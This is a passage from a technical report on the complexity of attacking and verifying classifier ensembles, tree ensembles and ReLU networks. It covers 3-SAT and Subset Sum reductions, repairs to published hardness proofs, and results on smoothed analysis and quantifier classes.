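The restriction to 0/1 features also explains why the same paper can prove hardness for just two linear members, which seems to conflict with the easy cases for linear classifiers. The proof reduces Subset Sum to deciding whether the ensemble's prediction can change when some features are fixed and the rest are free. An appendix claims that the proofs for linear members carry over to continuous features, but for this problem they cannot unless P = NP. Two linear members have only four patterns of answers, and a linear program can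 test each pattern when the features are continuous within given ranges.

### Tree ensembles that are easy to check

A single tree is easy to attack. Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, so the attacker finds the nearest box with a wrong label. To fool k trees with one perturbation, the attacker must find one wrongly labeled leaf in each tree so that the k boxes and the region within the budget share a point. If each tree has at most ℓ leaves, there are at most ℓ^k combinations to check, which is polynomial in ℓ when k is fixed.

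Unlike half-planes, the boxes in a finite collection all share a point whenever every two of them overlap. The region within an ℓ∞ budget is itself a box, so the attacker can discard every leaf out of reach and look for k leaves, one per tree, that overlap in pairs within the budget. This is a version of the clique problem, which asks for k nodes of a network that are all linked to one another. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* uses the clique problem to show that checking a prediction of k trees is coW[1]-complete. Under standard assumptions, the exponent on the input size in the running time must therefore depend on k.

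*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) deals with large ensembles by restricting the thresholds instead of the number of trees. It starts from an example in which a feature has the value 11 and the attacker can change it by at most 2. One tree errs if the feature falls to 10 or below, and another errs if it rises above 12, so the attacker can fool either tree but not both. Such conflicts between attacks on individual trees make large ensembles hard to analyse.

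A *large-spread* ensemble has no such conflicts. If two trees test the same feature, their thresholds on it must be more than 2ε apart, so no feature can cross thresholds in both trees. The smallest attacks on different trees therefore change different features, and their sum fools all of those trees. To check a majority vote among m trees, the verifier finds the smallest attack on each tree, sorts the attacks by size, combines the smallest (m + 1)/2 and compares the size of the result with the maximum allowed. For an ensemble with N nodes in total, this takes time proportional to N + m log m.

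The joint question is even simpler for these ensembles, because the attacker combines the smallest attacks on all m trees without sorting them. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the norm of the combined attack is the largest of the individual norms, so a joint perturbation exists whenever the attacker can fool each tree separately. The condition that makes large-spread ensembles easy to verify therefore also rules out the disjoint vulnerability regions that an ensemble's designer would like to have. Under ℓ1, the individual norms add up, so a large ensemble can still resist a joint attack.

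Calzavara and colleagues trained ensembles of 101 trees to tell handwritten twos from sixes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, the large-spread ensemble was as accurate as an ordinary random forest (0.99) and provably robust on 94% of the test images. Their verifier took 129 seconds for the whole test set. For the ordinary forest, the exact verifier SILVA left 166 images undecided even with ten minutes per image. The large-spread restriction can reduce accuracy, which fell from 0.98 to 0.88 on a malware dataset at the largest budget. Deciding whether a forest contains a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard, so the training algorithm picks trees greedily and shifts thresholds that are too close together.

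For boosted trees the norm makes a larger difference. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that a large-spread ensemble with summed scores can be verified in linear time under an ℓ∞ budget, because the attacker can pick the reachable leaf in each tree that changes the score the most. Under ℓ1, these changes all draw on one shared budget, and a change that uses more of it may also help the attacker more. Choosing among them is a knapsack problem, which the paper proves NP-hard by a reduction from Subset Sum.

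For each number r in a list of m positive whole numbers, the reduction builds a one-question tree that adds r to the score if the tree's own feature exceeds r. Both the budget and the score needed for an error equal the target G. Each feature starts at 1/(m + 1) instead of 0, which slightly reduces the change needed to exceed r, but the total reduction is less than 1. The chosen numbers must add up to at least G to cause an error and to less than G + 1 to stay within the budget, so their sum is exactly G. As in Perdomo and Singer's proof, the hardness comes from numbers with many digits. Fooling every tree individually involves no choice, since the attacker only has to add up the changes needed for all of them.

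The paper states the same hardness result for the ℓ0 "norm", which counts the changed features, but this result does not hold unless P = NP. The reduction builds a tree with r features for the number r, which is exponential in the number of digits of r. The paper also gives a table-filling algorithm that runs in polynomial time for ℓ0, because the attacker never needs a budget larger than the number of features.

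Ordinary boosted ensembles were slow to verify in only some of the timing experiments. On 500 clothing images at the largest ℓ∞ budget, SILVA took 3,448 seconds to verify an ordinary ensemble, while the new verifier took 4 seconds for a large-spread ensemble of the same size. On 500 digit images, both verifications took about 3 seconds.

### Four labels make the joint question hard

Finding a joint perturbation is NP-hard even when every member of the ensemble is a linear classifier with four labels. The proof below was derived for this report, though an equivalent one may well have been published.

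Take a 3-SAT formula with variables a₁, …, a_n and m clauses. The input x is the origin of n-dimensional space, so the perturbed input is v itself. Coordinate v_i stands for variable a_i, and its sign stands for the truth value. A literal gets the score

- v_i if the literal is a_i,
- −v_i if the literal is "not a_i".

For each clause, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the scores of its three literals. The clause's member gives the true label a constant score of 1/2 and the three wrong labels scores of s₁, s₂ and s₃. For the clause (a₁ or not a₂ or a₃), the four scores are 1/2, v₁, −v₂ and v₃. All four are linear functions of v with weights of 0, 1 or −1. At v = 0 the wrong labels score 0, so every member classifies the clean input correctly.

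Suppose first that some assignment satisfies the formula. Set v_i = 1 if a_i is true and v_i = −1 if it is false. Each clause has at least one true literal, whose score of 1 exceeds 1/2, so every member errs. The perturbation has norm 1 under ℓ∞, √n under ℓ2 and n under ℓ1, so any budget at least as large as its norm allows it.

Suppose that some perturbation v fools every member. Let a_i be true if v_i is positive and false otherwise. In each member, some wrong label scores at least 1/2, so the corresponding literal has a positive score. If the literal is a_i, then v_i is positive and a_i is true. If it is "not a_i", then v_i is negative and a_i is false. The literal is therefore true, and so is the clause. This direction holds for perturbations of any size and in any norm.

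A joint perturbation therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. The proof doesn't depend on how members break ties. Two true literals can make two wrong labels tie at 1, but the member is wrong whichever of them it outputs. Adding 0.1 to the score of one wrong label and 0.2 to another removes these ties. Scaling the constants in all members by the same factor adapts the construction to any other budget.

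Each member is trivial to attack and to certify on its own. Moving one coordinate by slightly more than 1/2 in the right direction fools it, and it stays correct if no coordinate moves by 1/2 or more. The distance to the nearest error is exactly 1/2 under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for every member of every ensemble that the reduction produces. A satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula with the same number of clauses therefore give ensembles whose members are equally robust individually, but only the satisfiable formula's ensemble has a joint perturbation.

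This proof uses only small numbers, unlike the reductions from Subset Sum, and the attacker must fool every member, unlike in the hard problem for two-label linear members. The hardness comes from choosing which wrong label each member should output. A member's vulnerability region is a union of three convex pieces, one per wrong label. Once the attacker has chosen a label for every member, a single convex program can decide whether a perturbation within the budget produces those labels, but there are 3^m ways to choose them. The chosen labels also serve as a certificate for a *yes*-answer, which a linear program can check under an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget. The joint question is therefore NP-complete in those norms for linear members with four labels.

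### Three labels, small trees and small networks

Three labels are enough under an ℓ∞ budget of 1. In that case, some classifiers in the ensemble force every coordinate away from zero, and the others test the clauses.

Each variable has a three-label ensemble member that gives the true label a score of 1/2 and the two wrong labels scores of v_i and −v_i. It errs when |v_i| is above 1/2. An attacker who fools all of these members must therefore make every coordinate v_i either greater than 1/2 or less than −1/2, so each can be read as "true" or "false". The voting construction uses 0/1 features for this purpose.

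For each clause there is a two-label member that errs when

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + 2(v₀ − 1) > −3/2.

The extra coordinate v₀ does not correspond to any variable. The term 2(v₀ − 1) makes the left side −2 at the clean input, so the member classifies that input correctly. Without the term, the left side would be 0 and the member would misclassify it.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, the attacker sets v₀ = 1 and every other coordinate to 1 or −1 to match the assignment. The extra term vanishes, and the sum of the three literal scores is at least 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so every clause member errs. Conversely, suppose that v fools all the members but the signs of its coordinates make some clause false. That clause's three literal scores are all below −1/2, so their sum is below −3/2. The budget keeps v₀ at or below 1, so the extra term cannot raise the total, and the clause member is correct. This contradicts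 the assumption that v fools every member, so the signs must satisfy every clause.

If ties count as errors, −3/2 has to become −5/4, because otherwise literal scores of exactly −1/2 could fool all the members at once. The clause members can also have a third label that always scores −10 and so never wins, which lets the whole ensemble use the same three labels. For linear members, the problem can be solved in polynomial time with two labels, so it becomes hard when a third is added.

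Members with two labels need some other source of non-convexity, and three ReLUs provide it. For each clause, take a small network that errs when

max(s₁ − 1/2, 0) + max(s₂ − 1/2, 0) + max(s₃ − 1/2, 0) > 1/4.

At v = 0 the left side is 0, and the member is correct. If the coordinates encode a satisfying assignment with values of 1 and −1, at least one term is 1/2 and the member errs. If the left side reaches 1/4, at least one literal has a score above 1/2 and is therefore true. The proof for four labels carries over, again for any norm with a large enough budget. Each network depends on only three inputs and has three hidden units, so fooling an ensemble of ReLU networks is hard even when every network is small.

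Two-label trees also work, but those of Kantchelian and colleagues need one change. In their reduction, a tree gives a negative output only when its clause is false. If a variable appears both with and without "not", the clauses containing it cannot all be false together, so there would be no clean input that every tree classifies correctly. Adding a feature v₀ solves this problem. Each tree first tests whether v₀ is above 0.5 and gives the true label if it is not. Otherwise it tests the three variables of its clause and gives the wrong label unless all three literals are false. Every tree then classifies the clean input 0 correctly, and an attacker must raise v₀ above 0.5 and satisfy the formula to fool all the trees.

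This version bears on counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change to their data would have altered a classifier's decision, for instance on a loan. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews how hard such explanations are to compute. One variant asks for a change that leads to the desired label on every model in a set, so that the advice remains valid if the lender updates its model. The review lists the effect of this requirement on complexity as unknown. For a finite set of decision trees, given one by one, the requirement turns a polynomial problem into an NP-hard one. The linear members with four labels don't show this, because a counterfactual specifies the desired label. The region where each member assigns that label is convex, so the problem is easy again.

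### Eight members, of which any seven err together

Three variables a, b and c allow eight different clauses that use all three of them, from (a or b or c) to (not a or not b or not c). The formula that joins all eight by "and" is unsatisfiable, because every assignment makes exactly one of the clauses false. Setting all three variables true, for example, violates only (not a or not b or not c).

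The corresponding ensemble has eight members, each a classifier with four labels on a three-dimensional input space. The perturbation (1, 1, 1) fools every member except the one for (not a or not b or not c). Each of the eight perturbations (±1, ±1, ±1) fails to fool exactly one member, and that member is different for each perturbation, so for any seven members there is a perturbation that fools them all. No perturbation of any size fools all eight.

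Here every group of seven members has a perturbation that fools all seven, but no perturbation fools the full ensemble. Helly's theorem rules this out for two-label linear members in three dimensions, where checking every group of four is enough. Some larger unsatisfiable formulas also become satisfiable when any one clause is dropped, so checking groups of some fixed size can't replace checking the whole ensemble.

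With a smaller budget the attacker can move fewer coordinates as far as 1/2. Each coordinate that gets there halves the number of members that remain correct. Under the ℓ2 norm, and with ties counted as errors, the thresholds are 1/2, √2/2 and √3/2:

| Budget (ℓ2) | Coordinates that can reach ±1/2 | Most members one perturbation fools | Best randomized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.50 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
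| from 0.50 to below 0.71 | 1 | 4 of 8 | 1/2 |
| from 0.71 to below 0.87 | 2 | 6 of 8 | 3/4 |
| 0.87 or more | 3 | 7 of 8 | 7/8 |

The last column follows from symmetry. If the budget allows the corners, an attacker who picks one of the eight at random fools each member with probability 7/8. No randomized attack can do better, because the eight error rates add up to at most 7, by the same counting argument as for the three classifiers in the plane.

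If each member casts one vote, the perturbation (1, 1, 1) leaves the true label with a single vote. The other seven votes are split among three wrong labels, so at least one of them gets three or more and the ensemble errs. If the ensemble instead averages its members' scores, it never errs. Four members give the first wrong label a score of v_a and the other four give it −v_a, so it averages zero, as do the other two wrong labels. The true label averages 1/2 under every perturbation. An ensemble that averages scores can therefore be perfectly robust even when one perturbation fools seven of its eight members.

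### Why more than seven eighths is hard

The attack with random corners works on any formula whose clauses each contain three different variables. A random assignment makes a clause false only if all three of its literals are false, which happens with probability 1/8. A random corner therefore fools each classifier with probability 7/8, and the attacker doesn't need to know the formula.

An attacker who wants one fixed perturbation can also find one that fools at least 7/8 of the members in polynomial time. The method sets the coordinates one at a time. For each, it tries 1 and −1, computes how many members would err on average if all later coordinates were random, and keeps the value with the higher average. This average starts at 7/8 of the members and never falls, so the final corner fools at least that many.

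Doing better is hard even when much better attacks exist. Johan Håstad proved that, for every δ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas of this kind from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + δ of the clauses. The construction preserves these fractions exactly, because any perturbation gives an assignment that satisfies the clause of every member it fools, and any assignment gives a corner that fools the member for every clause it satisfies.

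It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish an ensemble in which one perturbation fools every member from one in which no perturbation fools more than a fraction 7/8 + δ of the members, for any constant δ > 0. Suppose a polynomial-time attack were guaranteed to fool at least 88% of the members whenever some perturbation fools them all. Running it on a formula's ensemble would distinguish Håstad's two cases with δ = 0.004, so no such attack exists unless P = NP.

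The same gap applies to randomized attacks. If a joint perturbation exists, the best misclassification value is 1. If no perturbation fools more than a fraction 7/8 + δ of the members, then under any randomized attack the members' average error rate is at most 7/8 + δ, so the lowest member's error rate is also at most 7/8 + δ. Choosing corners at random guarantees 7/8 in either case, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the best value is 1 or at most 7/8 + δ. The result also holds for the networks with three ReLUs and, once the attacker has raised v₀, for the two-label trees.

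## A single ReLU network that encodes a 3-SAT formula

An ensemble can encode a 3-SAT formula by having each member test one clause. A single ReLU network can also test all the clauses and add up the results, so the attacker's problem is NP-hard even for an ensemble with one member. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used this idea to argue that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. As printed, the reduction turns every formula into a yes-instance, but the error is easy to correct, and later papers show that the problem stays hard for much simpler networks.

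Their problem is to decide, given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether some input meets the input constraints and produces an output that meets the output constraints. An attack under an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget has this form. The input constraints describe the budget, and the output constraint requires a particular wrong label to score at least as high as the true one. With k labels, there are k − 1 such instances, one for each wrong label.

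### Four gadgets

Katz and colleagues build the network from small parts called gadgets. Each variable of the formula becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true.

- The negation gadget computes 1 − x.
- The "or" gadget takes the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ of a clause's literals and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).
- The "and" gadget adds up the outputs of the n clauses, and an output constraint requires the sum to be n.
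- A fourth gadget, one per variable, computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small number ε (a tolerance here, not a budget). An output constraint requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. Its purpose is to keep x within ε of 0 or 1.

The ReLU in the "or" gadget caps the output at 1. Without this cap, a clause with three true literals could make up for two clauses with none.

For the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c), the literals of the first clause add up to a + b + c and those of the second to (1 − a) + (1 − b) + c. The network computes these values:

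| Input (a, b, c) | Literal sums | Clause outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0) | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.4 and 1 | 1.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

When all inputs are 0 or 1, the total is 2 exactly when the assignment satisfies both clauses. The last row also reaches 2, although its input doesn't correspond to any assignment. The fourth gadget is supposed to exclude such inputs.

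Because that gadget would still allow small deviations from 0 and 1, Katz and colleagues only require a total of at least n(1 − ε). If every input really were within ε of 0 or 1, this threshold would rule out any false clause. A false clause would contribute at most 3ε and the other clauses at most 1 each, so the total would be at most n − 1 + 3ε. This is below n(1 − ε) whenever ε < 1/(n + 3), or ε < 1/5 for two clauses.

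### The gadget that excludes nothing

With ε = 0.1, the fourth gadget's output falls from 0.1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.1, stays at 0 until x = 0.9, and rises back to 0.1 at x = 1. These outputs all lie between 0 and 0.1, so the constraint allows every x from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021) point this out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* with the example x = 2ε, where the output is 0.

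As a result, the reduction fails completely. If every input is 1/2, every literal is also 1/2, each clause's literals add up to 3/2, and each "or" gadget outputs 1, so the outputs add up to n for any formula. The unsatisfiable formula with all eight clauses on three variables has a total of 8, the same as if every clause were true.

Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

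which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2, and require the result to be 0. This happens only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the inputs need no other constraint. The total must then be exactly n, and the network meets its constraints if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

The original gadget would also have worked if the constraint had required an output of exactly ε instead of one from 0 to ε. For any positive ε up to 1/2, the output equals ε only at x = 0 and x = 1. According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues corrected the hardness proof differently in an extended version of their paper.

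A 2018 proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska also has a problem with how it represents truth values as real numbers. It uses the sign function and treats all negative numbers as "false". Sälzer and Lange observe that −3 and −1 have the same sign, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have different signs. Inputs that represent the same truth value can therefore lead to sums that represent different ones.

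### Short evidence for a yes-answer

NP-completeness also requires yes-answers to have short evidence. Katz and colleagues use the input x as evidence, since running the network on x confirms that x meets the constraints. But x consists of real numbers, and their proof doesn't show that some suitable x has a short description. Marro and Lombardi avoid this problem by fixing the number of bits per input.

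Sälzer and Lange use different evidence, with one bit per ReLU that records whether the unit is active. Once the bit is fixed, the equation y = max(0, t) splits into linear conditions:

- t ≥ 0 and y = t if the unit is active,
- t ≤ 0 and y = 0 if it is inactive.

All the constraints are then linear, and a linear program can check in polynomial time whether they have a solution. The evidence has only one entry per ReLU. An extended version of the paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), proves the same result for every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces and supplies the missing argument for using x as evidence. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with a description of polynomial length. So if the weights are rational and a suitable x exists, there is one with a short description.

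This proof also gives an algorithm that solves one linear program for each pattern of active and inactive units, of which a network with r ReLUs has at most 2^r. For a fixed r, the algorithm takes polynomial time however many inputs the network has. The repaired network for the two-clause formula has eight ReLUs, two for the clauses and two for each of the three variables, so the algorithm would solve up to 256 linear programs, while the formula has only eight possible assignments.

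### One hidden layer is enough

In the same paper, Sälzer and Lange fit the whole reduction into one hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, let s_C(x) be the sum of the literal values of clause C. The network computes

y(x) = |x₁ − 1/2| + … + |x_n − 1/2| − Σ_C max(0, 1 − s_C(x)).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs and each clause takes one, so the network has 2n + m hidden units. The inputs range from 0 to 1, and the output constraint is y = n/2. The absolute values add up to n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and each false clause then subtracts 1 from the output. The network can therefore output n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

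This construction becomes an attack if the clean input is the centre (1/2, …, 1/2) and the ℓ∞ budget is 1/2, because the allowed inputs are then exactly those with coordinates between 0 and 1. The wrong label has score y, and the true label has the constant score n/2 − 1/2. At the centre y is 0, so the network classifies the clean input correctly. If the formula is satisfiable, some perturbation raises y to n/2 and fools the network.

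If the formula is unsatisfiable and each clause has three different variables, y never exceeds n/2 − 1. Let δ_i be the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. The absolute values add up to n/2 minus the sum of all δ_i. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 makes some clause false, so before rounding, that clause's three literals equal the δ_i of their variables. The clause therefore subtracts at least 1 minus the sum of those three δ_i, which leaves y at least 1 below n/2. Since the maximum of y is either n/2 or at most n/2 − 1, the proof doesn't depend on how the network breaks ties. For the two-clause formula, the true label's score is 1, while y is 1.5 at (1, 0, 0) and 0.5 at (1, 1, 0).

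Sälzer and Lange also restrict the connections and the weights. They argue that the problem remains NP-hard for the class of networks in each row of the table. A "simple" constraint concerns one input or one output.

| Networks | Constraints |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, one output | simple |
| Each ReLU has at most one input with non-zero weight; nodes without a ReLU may have more | simple |
| Every node is a ReLU with at most two such inputs | simple |
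| Every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d | simple |
| Every weight and bias is −c or c, for any fixed positive rational number c | any linear constraints |

Two of the printed proofs need small corrections. The proof in the second row requires only that the variable gadgets' outputs sum to zero, and it does not bound the inputs. An input of 1/2 contributes −1/2 and an input of 3/2 contributes 1/2, so the two cancel. Restricting the inputs to [0, 1] fixes this. In the fourth row, the "or" gadget adds the signals of true literals to a positive constant instead of subtracting them, so its ReLU never outputs zero. Passing each signal through an extra node with weight −c corrects the sign.

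### Few inputs, many layers

These reductions use at least one input coordinate per variable, so the input dimension grows with the formula. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) examine whether a small input dimension d makes verification easy. Their networks have ℓ layers, with ℓ − 1 hidden ReLU layers followed by a linear layer. With at most n units per hidden layer, such a network divides the input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions and is linear on each. An algorithm can list these regions and solve the verification problem on each one separately. With one hidden layer, n hyperplanes cut the space into these regions, as they do for an ensemble of n linear classifiers.

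The paper's basic problem, positivity, is to decide whether some input makes the network's single output greater than zero. For every ℓ ≥ 2, positivity is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to d. Even W[1]-hardness, which holds for linear classifiers, makes it unlikely that d can be removed from the exponent of the running time, and complexity theorists presume that the higher levels are harder still.

The lower bound on the running time uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, and for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d, so enumerating the regions is essentially optimal. The proof starts from a version of the clique problem in which the k nodes must all have different colours, and builds a ReLU network whose input dimension is proportional to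 k. Hard instances of 3-SAT need one coordinate per variable, which is far too many for this kind of bound.

Positivity places no limit on the input, but with one hidden layer a budget makes no difference to the hardness. A zonotope is the set of all sums t₁a₁ + … + t_na_n, where a₁, …, a_n are fixed vectors and each t_i lies between 0 and 1. The zonotope of the vectors a_i is contained in the zonotope of the vectors b_j exactly when

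Σ_i max(0, a_i·v) − Σ_j max(0, b_j·v) ≤ 0 for every v.

The left side is a network with one hidden layer and no biases, so halving v halves the output. If some v gives a positive output, shrinking v to fit any given budget keeps the output positive. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding non-containment is W[1]-hard with respect to d. It is therefore also W[1]-hard to attack a network that errs when this output is positive, however small the budget.

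If the number of layers can grow, positivity is NP-hard even for networks with one input coordinate, because a deep enough network can compute a function of one variable with exponentially many linear pieces. Froese and colleagues show that it is also NP-hard to approximate a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor.

### Random noise on the weights

Many reductions rely on exact coincidences, such as an output that reaches n/2 but never exceeds it. If such coincidences caused the hardness, a little random noise on the weights would make verification easy. Noise has this effect on the simplex method for linear programs, which can be very slow in the worst case but is fast on average once the coefficients are randomly altered. In smoothed analysis, as this approach is called, an adversary chooses the instance, slight random noise is added to its numbers, and the running time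 is averaged over the noise alone.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves the claim in its title for a noise model in which every weight and bias independently receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Each noisy value is then rounded to a multiple of 2^(−B), where B is the number of bits in the instance's longest coefficient, and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The input range and output threshold do not change.

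The theorem concerns verifiers that always give the right answer. If one of them had an expected running time polynomial in B, 1/σ and the size of the network for every network the adversary might choose, then randomized polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem in NP with a small probability of error, which most researchers think is impossible. The theorem holds even at σ = 2^(−11), or about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, at most three inputs per hidden unit, and original coefficients between −1 and 1.

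The proof needs the largest outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas to differ by an amount that grows with the network. In Sälzer and Lange's one-layer construction, these outputs may differ by only 1, while the combined effect of the noise can grow with the number of coefficients. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's theorem with δ = 1/40, so that each formula is either satisfiable or has no assignment that satisfies more than 9/10 of its clauses.

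His network has four ReLUs per clause. Three of them compute max(0, q − 1/2), one for each literal value q, and the network adds 2/3 of each result. The fourth computes max(0, a − 1/3), where a is the average of the three literal values, and the network subtracts the result. If k literals are true and the rest false, the first three units add k/3, and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1. Each true clause therefore contributes 1/3 and each false clause 0. Rounding an input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so values such as 1/2 give the attacker no advantage.

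With m clauses, the largest output is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 3m/10 in the other case. The threshold is halfway between them at 19m/60, which leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. Soltanalian bounds the effect of the noise by adding up the largest influence each coefficient can have on the output. These influences add up to at most 23m, so at σ = 2^(−11) the expected value of the bound is about 0.009m, roughly half the margin. The noise makes the answer wrong with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is at most e^(−8) because the construction always has at least 64 clauses.

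His simulations show why the margin has to grow. He combined up to 128 copies of a small network and looked for the noise level at which the bound still guaranteed the right answer half the time. This level stayed near 0.0011 when the margin grew with the number of copies, but fell from 0.00115 to 0.0000085 when the margin stayed fixed.

The result comes from a technical report by a single author, Soltanalian, who acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. A few lines of algebra are enough to check the central identity for the largest output. The theorem does not imply that trained networks are hard to verify, because the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added.

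### Questions with more than one quantifier

An attack is possible if *there exists* an input that causes an error. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies other security questions by their quantifiers, "there exists" and "for every". He starts from a 1985 theorem by Sontag about statements that involve only linear conditions on real numbers. Such conditions can describe a fixed ReLU network, so each alternation between the two quantifiers raises the problem by at most one level in the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP and coNP.

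| Question about a ReLU network | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does some allowed input give a forbidden output? | there exists an input | NP-complete |
| Does raising one given input never lower the output? | for every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Is the output independent of certain secret inputs? | for every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Does some trigger force a chosen label on every input? | there exists a trigger, for every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
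| Can a small perturbation change the label of every allowed input? | for every input, there exists a perturbation | in Π₂ᵖ; hardness open |
| Can small errors in the stored weights lead to a forbidden output? | there exist weights and an input | ∃ℝ-complete |

A trigger is a fixed patch of input values that an attacker writes over part of any input. Finding one resembles finding a joint perturbation, since one change has to succeed in many cases at once. But a joint perturbation only has to fool a finite list of classifiers, which is quick to check. A trigger has to work on every input in a region, and checking that is coNP-complete. The question of whether a trigger exists thus has the form "there exists … for every …", the form of problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. According to Wurm, no method that uses polynomially many robustness checks can detect triggers in all cases unless the polynomial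 hierarchy collapses.

The proof for triggers requires each patch value to come from a finite list. If patch values can be any real number, the attacker can avoid choosing a truth value by setting an input to 1/2, which in Wurm's network makes both a variable and its negation false. Whether the version with real values is equally hard remains open.

The last row of the table needs more than linear conditions because the network computes products of unknowns when both the weights and the values they multiply are unknown. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is ∃ℝ-complete even if every node is linear, although a linear program solves the same problem when the weights are fixed. The problem remains hard when each weight can vary only within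 a very narrow interval, but the proof requires some weights to appear on two connections, as shared weights do in networks for images. Soltanalian's noise, by contrast, changes the weights once, before the verifier starts, so the verifier deals with a fixed network.

### Which networks remain easy to verify

These theorems still allow for fast verification of networks with suitable structure. Soltanalian lists several possibilities that his result leaves open: monotonicity, a fixed input dimension, a bounded number of unstable units, special architectures, and margins produced by training. A fixed input dimension helps only if the number of layers is fixed too, and in practice only if d is very small.

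Monotone networks are the simplest case. Suppose that raising any input never reduces the wrong label's lead over the true one. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the best attack then adds ε to every coordinate, and running the network once on the perturbed input shows whether it succeeds. If all members of an ensemble are monotone in the same direction, this perturbation fools every member that can be fooled within the budget. Designers have to build monotonicity into the architecture, because checking it in an arbitrary trained network is coNP-complete.

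If the wrong label's lead is a convex function of the input, its maximum over the ℓ1 budget is at one of the 2d corners, where a single coordinate changes by ε or −ε, so the attacker can find it by trying them all. The ℓ∞ budget has 2^d corners, so the same method is practical only in low dimensions. Froese and colleagues find a similar contrast for networks whose output is convex in the input. For the ℓ1 norm, they can compute the output's largest rate of change in polynomial time, but for ℓ∞ their algorithm's running time depends heavily on d.

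Training can reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, which are active under some perturbations within the budget and inactive under others. The other ReLUs are linear within the budget, so a verifier needs to try both cases only for the unstable ones. If the absolute values of a first-layer unit's weights add up to 10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change the value entering its ReLU by at most about 0.31, so the unit is stable if that value is further than this from zero at the clean input. For a network with 100 ReLUs, 20 of them unstable, a verifier has to solve at most about a million linear programs instead of 10³⁰. For a joint perturbation, the verifier has to consider the unstable units of all the members together, so five such networks would again allow about 10³⁰ patterns.

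## The 2020 hardness proof for ensembles of ReLU networks

To prove hardness for ensembles, Gross and colleagues start from a single ReLU network with constraints on its inputs and outputs and turn each constraint into two classifiers. Their Theorem 1 states that, given a labelled data set, an ensemble, a budget and a number α, it is NP-hard to decide whether some randomized attack within the budget has a misclassification value of at least α. The theorem is correct, but the printed proof mishandles negative inputs and relies heavily on tied outputs. Both flaws are easy to repair, and the repaired proof shows that the problem is hard even for an ensemble with one member.

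### Two classifiers for each constraint

The proof starts from the problem that Katz and colleagues studied in *Reluplex*, whose hardness proof also needed a repair. Here, each of the network's n inputs and m outputs must lie in a given closed interval of non-negative numbers.

Gross and colleagues use a data set with a single point, the origin, and give it the true label 1. The only other label is 2. Since the clean input is 0, the perturbed input is v itself. For each constraint ℓ ≤ g(v) ≤ u, where a ReLU network computes g, they build two classifiers:

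- c_ℓ errs exactly when g(v) ≥ ℓ,
- c_u errs exactly when g(v) ≤ u.

A perturbation fools both exactly when it satisfies the constraint.

In their networks, every layer applies ReLU, including the last, so g(v) is never negative. The classifier c_ℓ adds one layer to g, with weights (0, 1) and biases (ℓ, 0). It gives label 1 the score ℓ and label 2 the score g(v). The classifier c_u adds two layers. The first computes max(0, g(v) − u), the amount by which g(v) exceeds its upper bound. The second has weights (0, −1) and biases (1, 1), which gives label 1 the score 1 and label 2 the score

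max(0, 1 − max(0, g(v) − u)).

When g(v) is at most u, both scores are 1 and the labels tie. When g(v) is above u, label 1 has the higher score. So c_u never outputs label 2, and all its errors are ties.

For g(v) = v, ℓ = 0.3 and u = 0.6, the scores for labels 1 and 2 are:

| v | Scores of c_ℓ | c_ℓ is | Scores of c_u | c_u is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.2 | correct | 1 and 1 | wrong (tie) |
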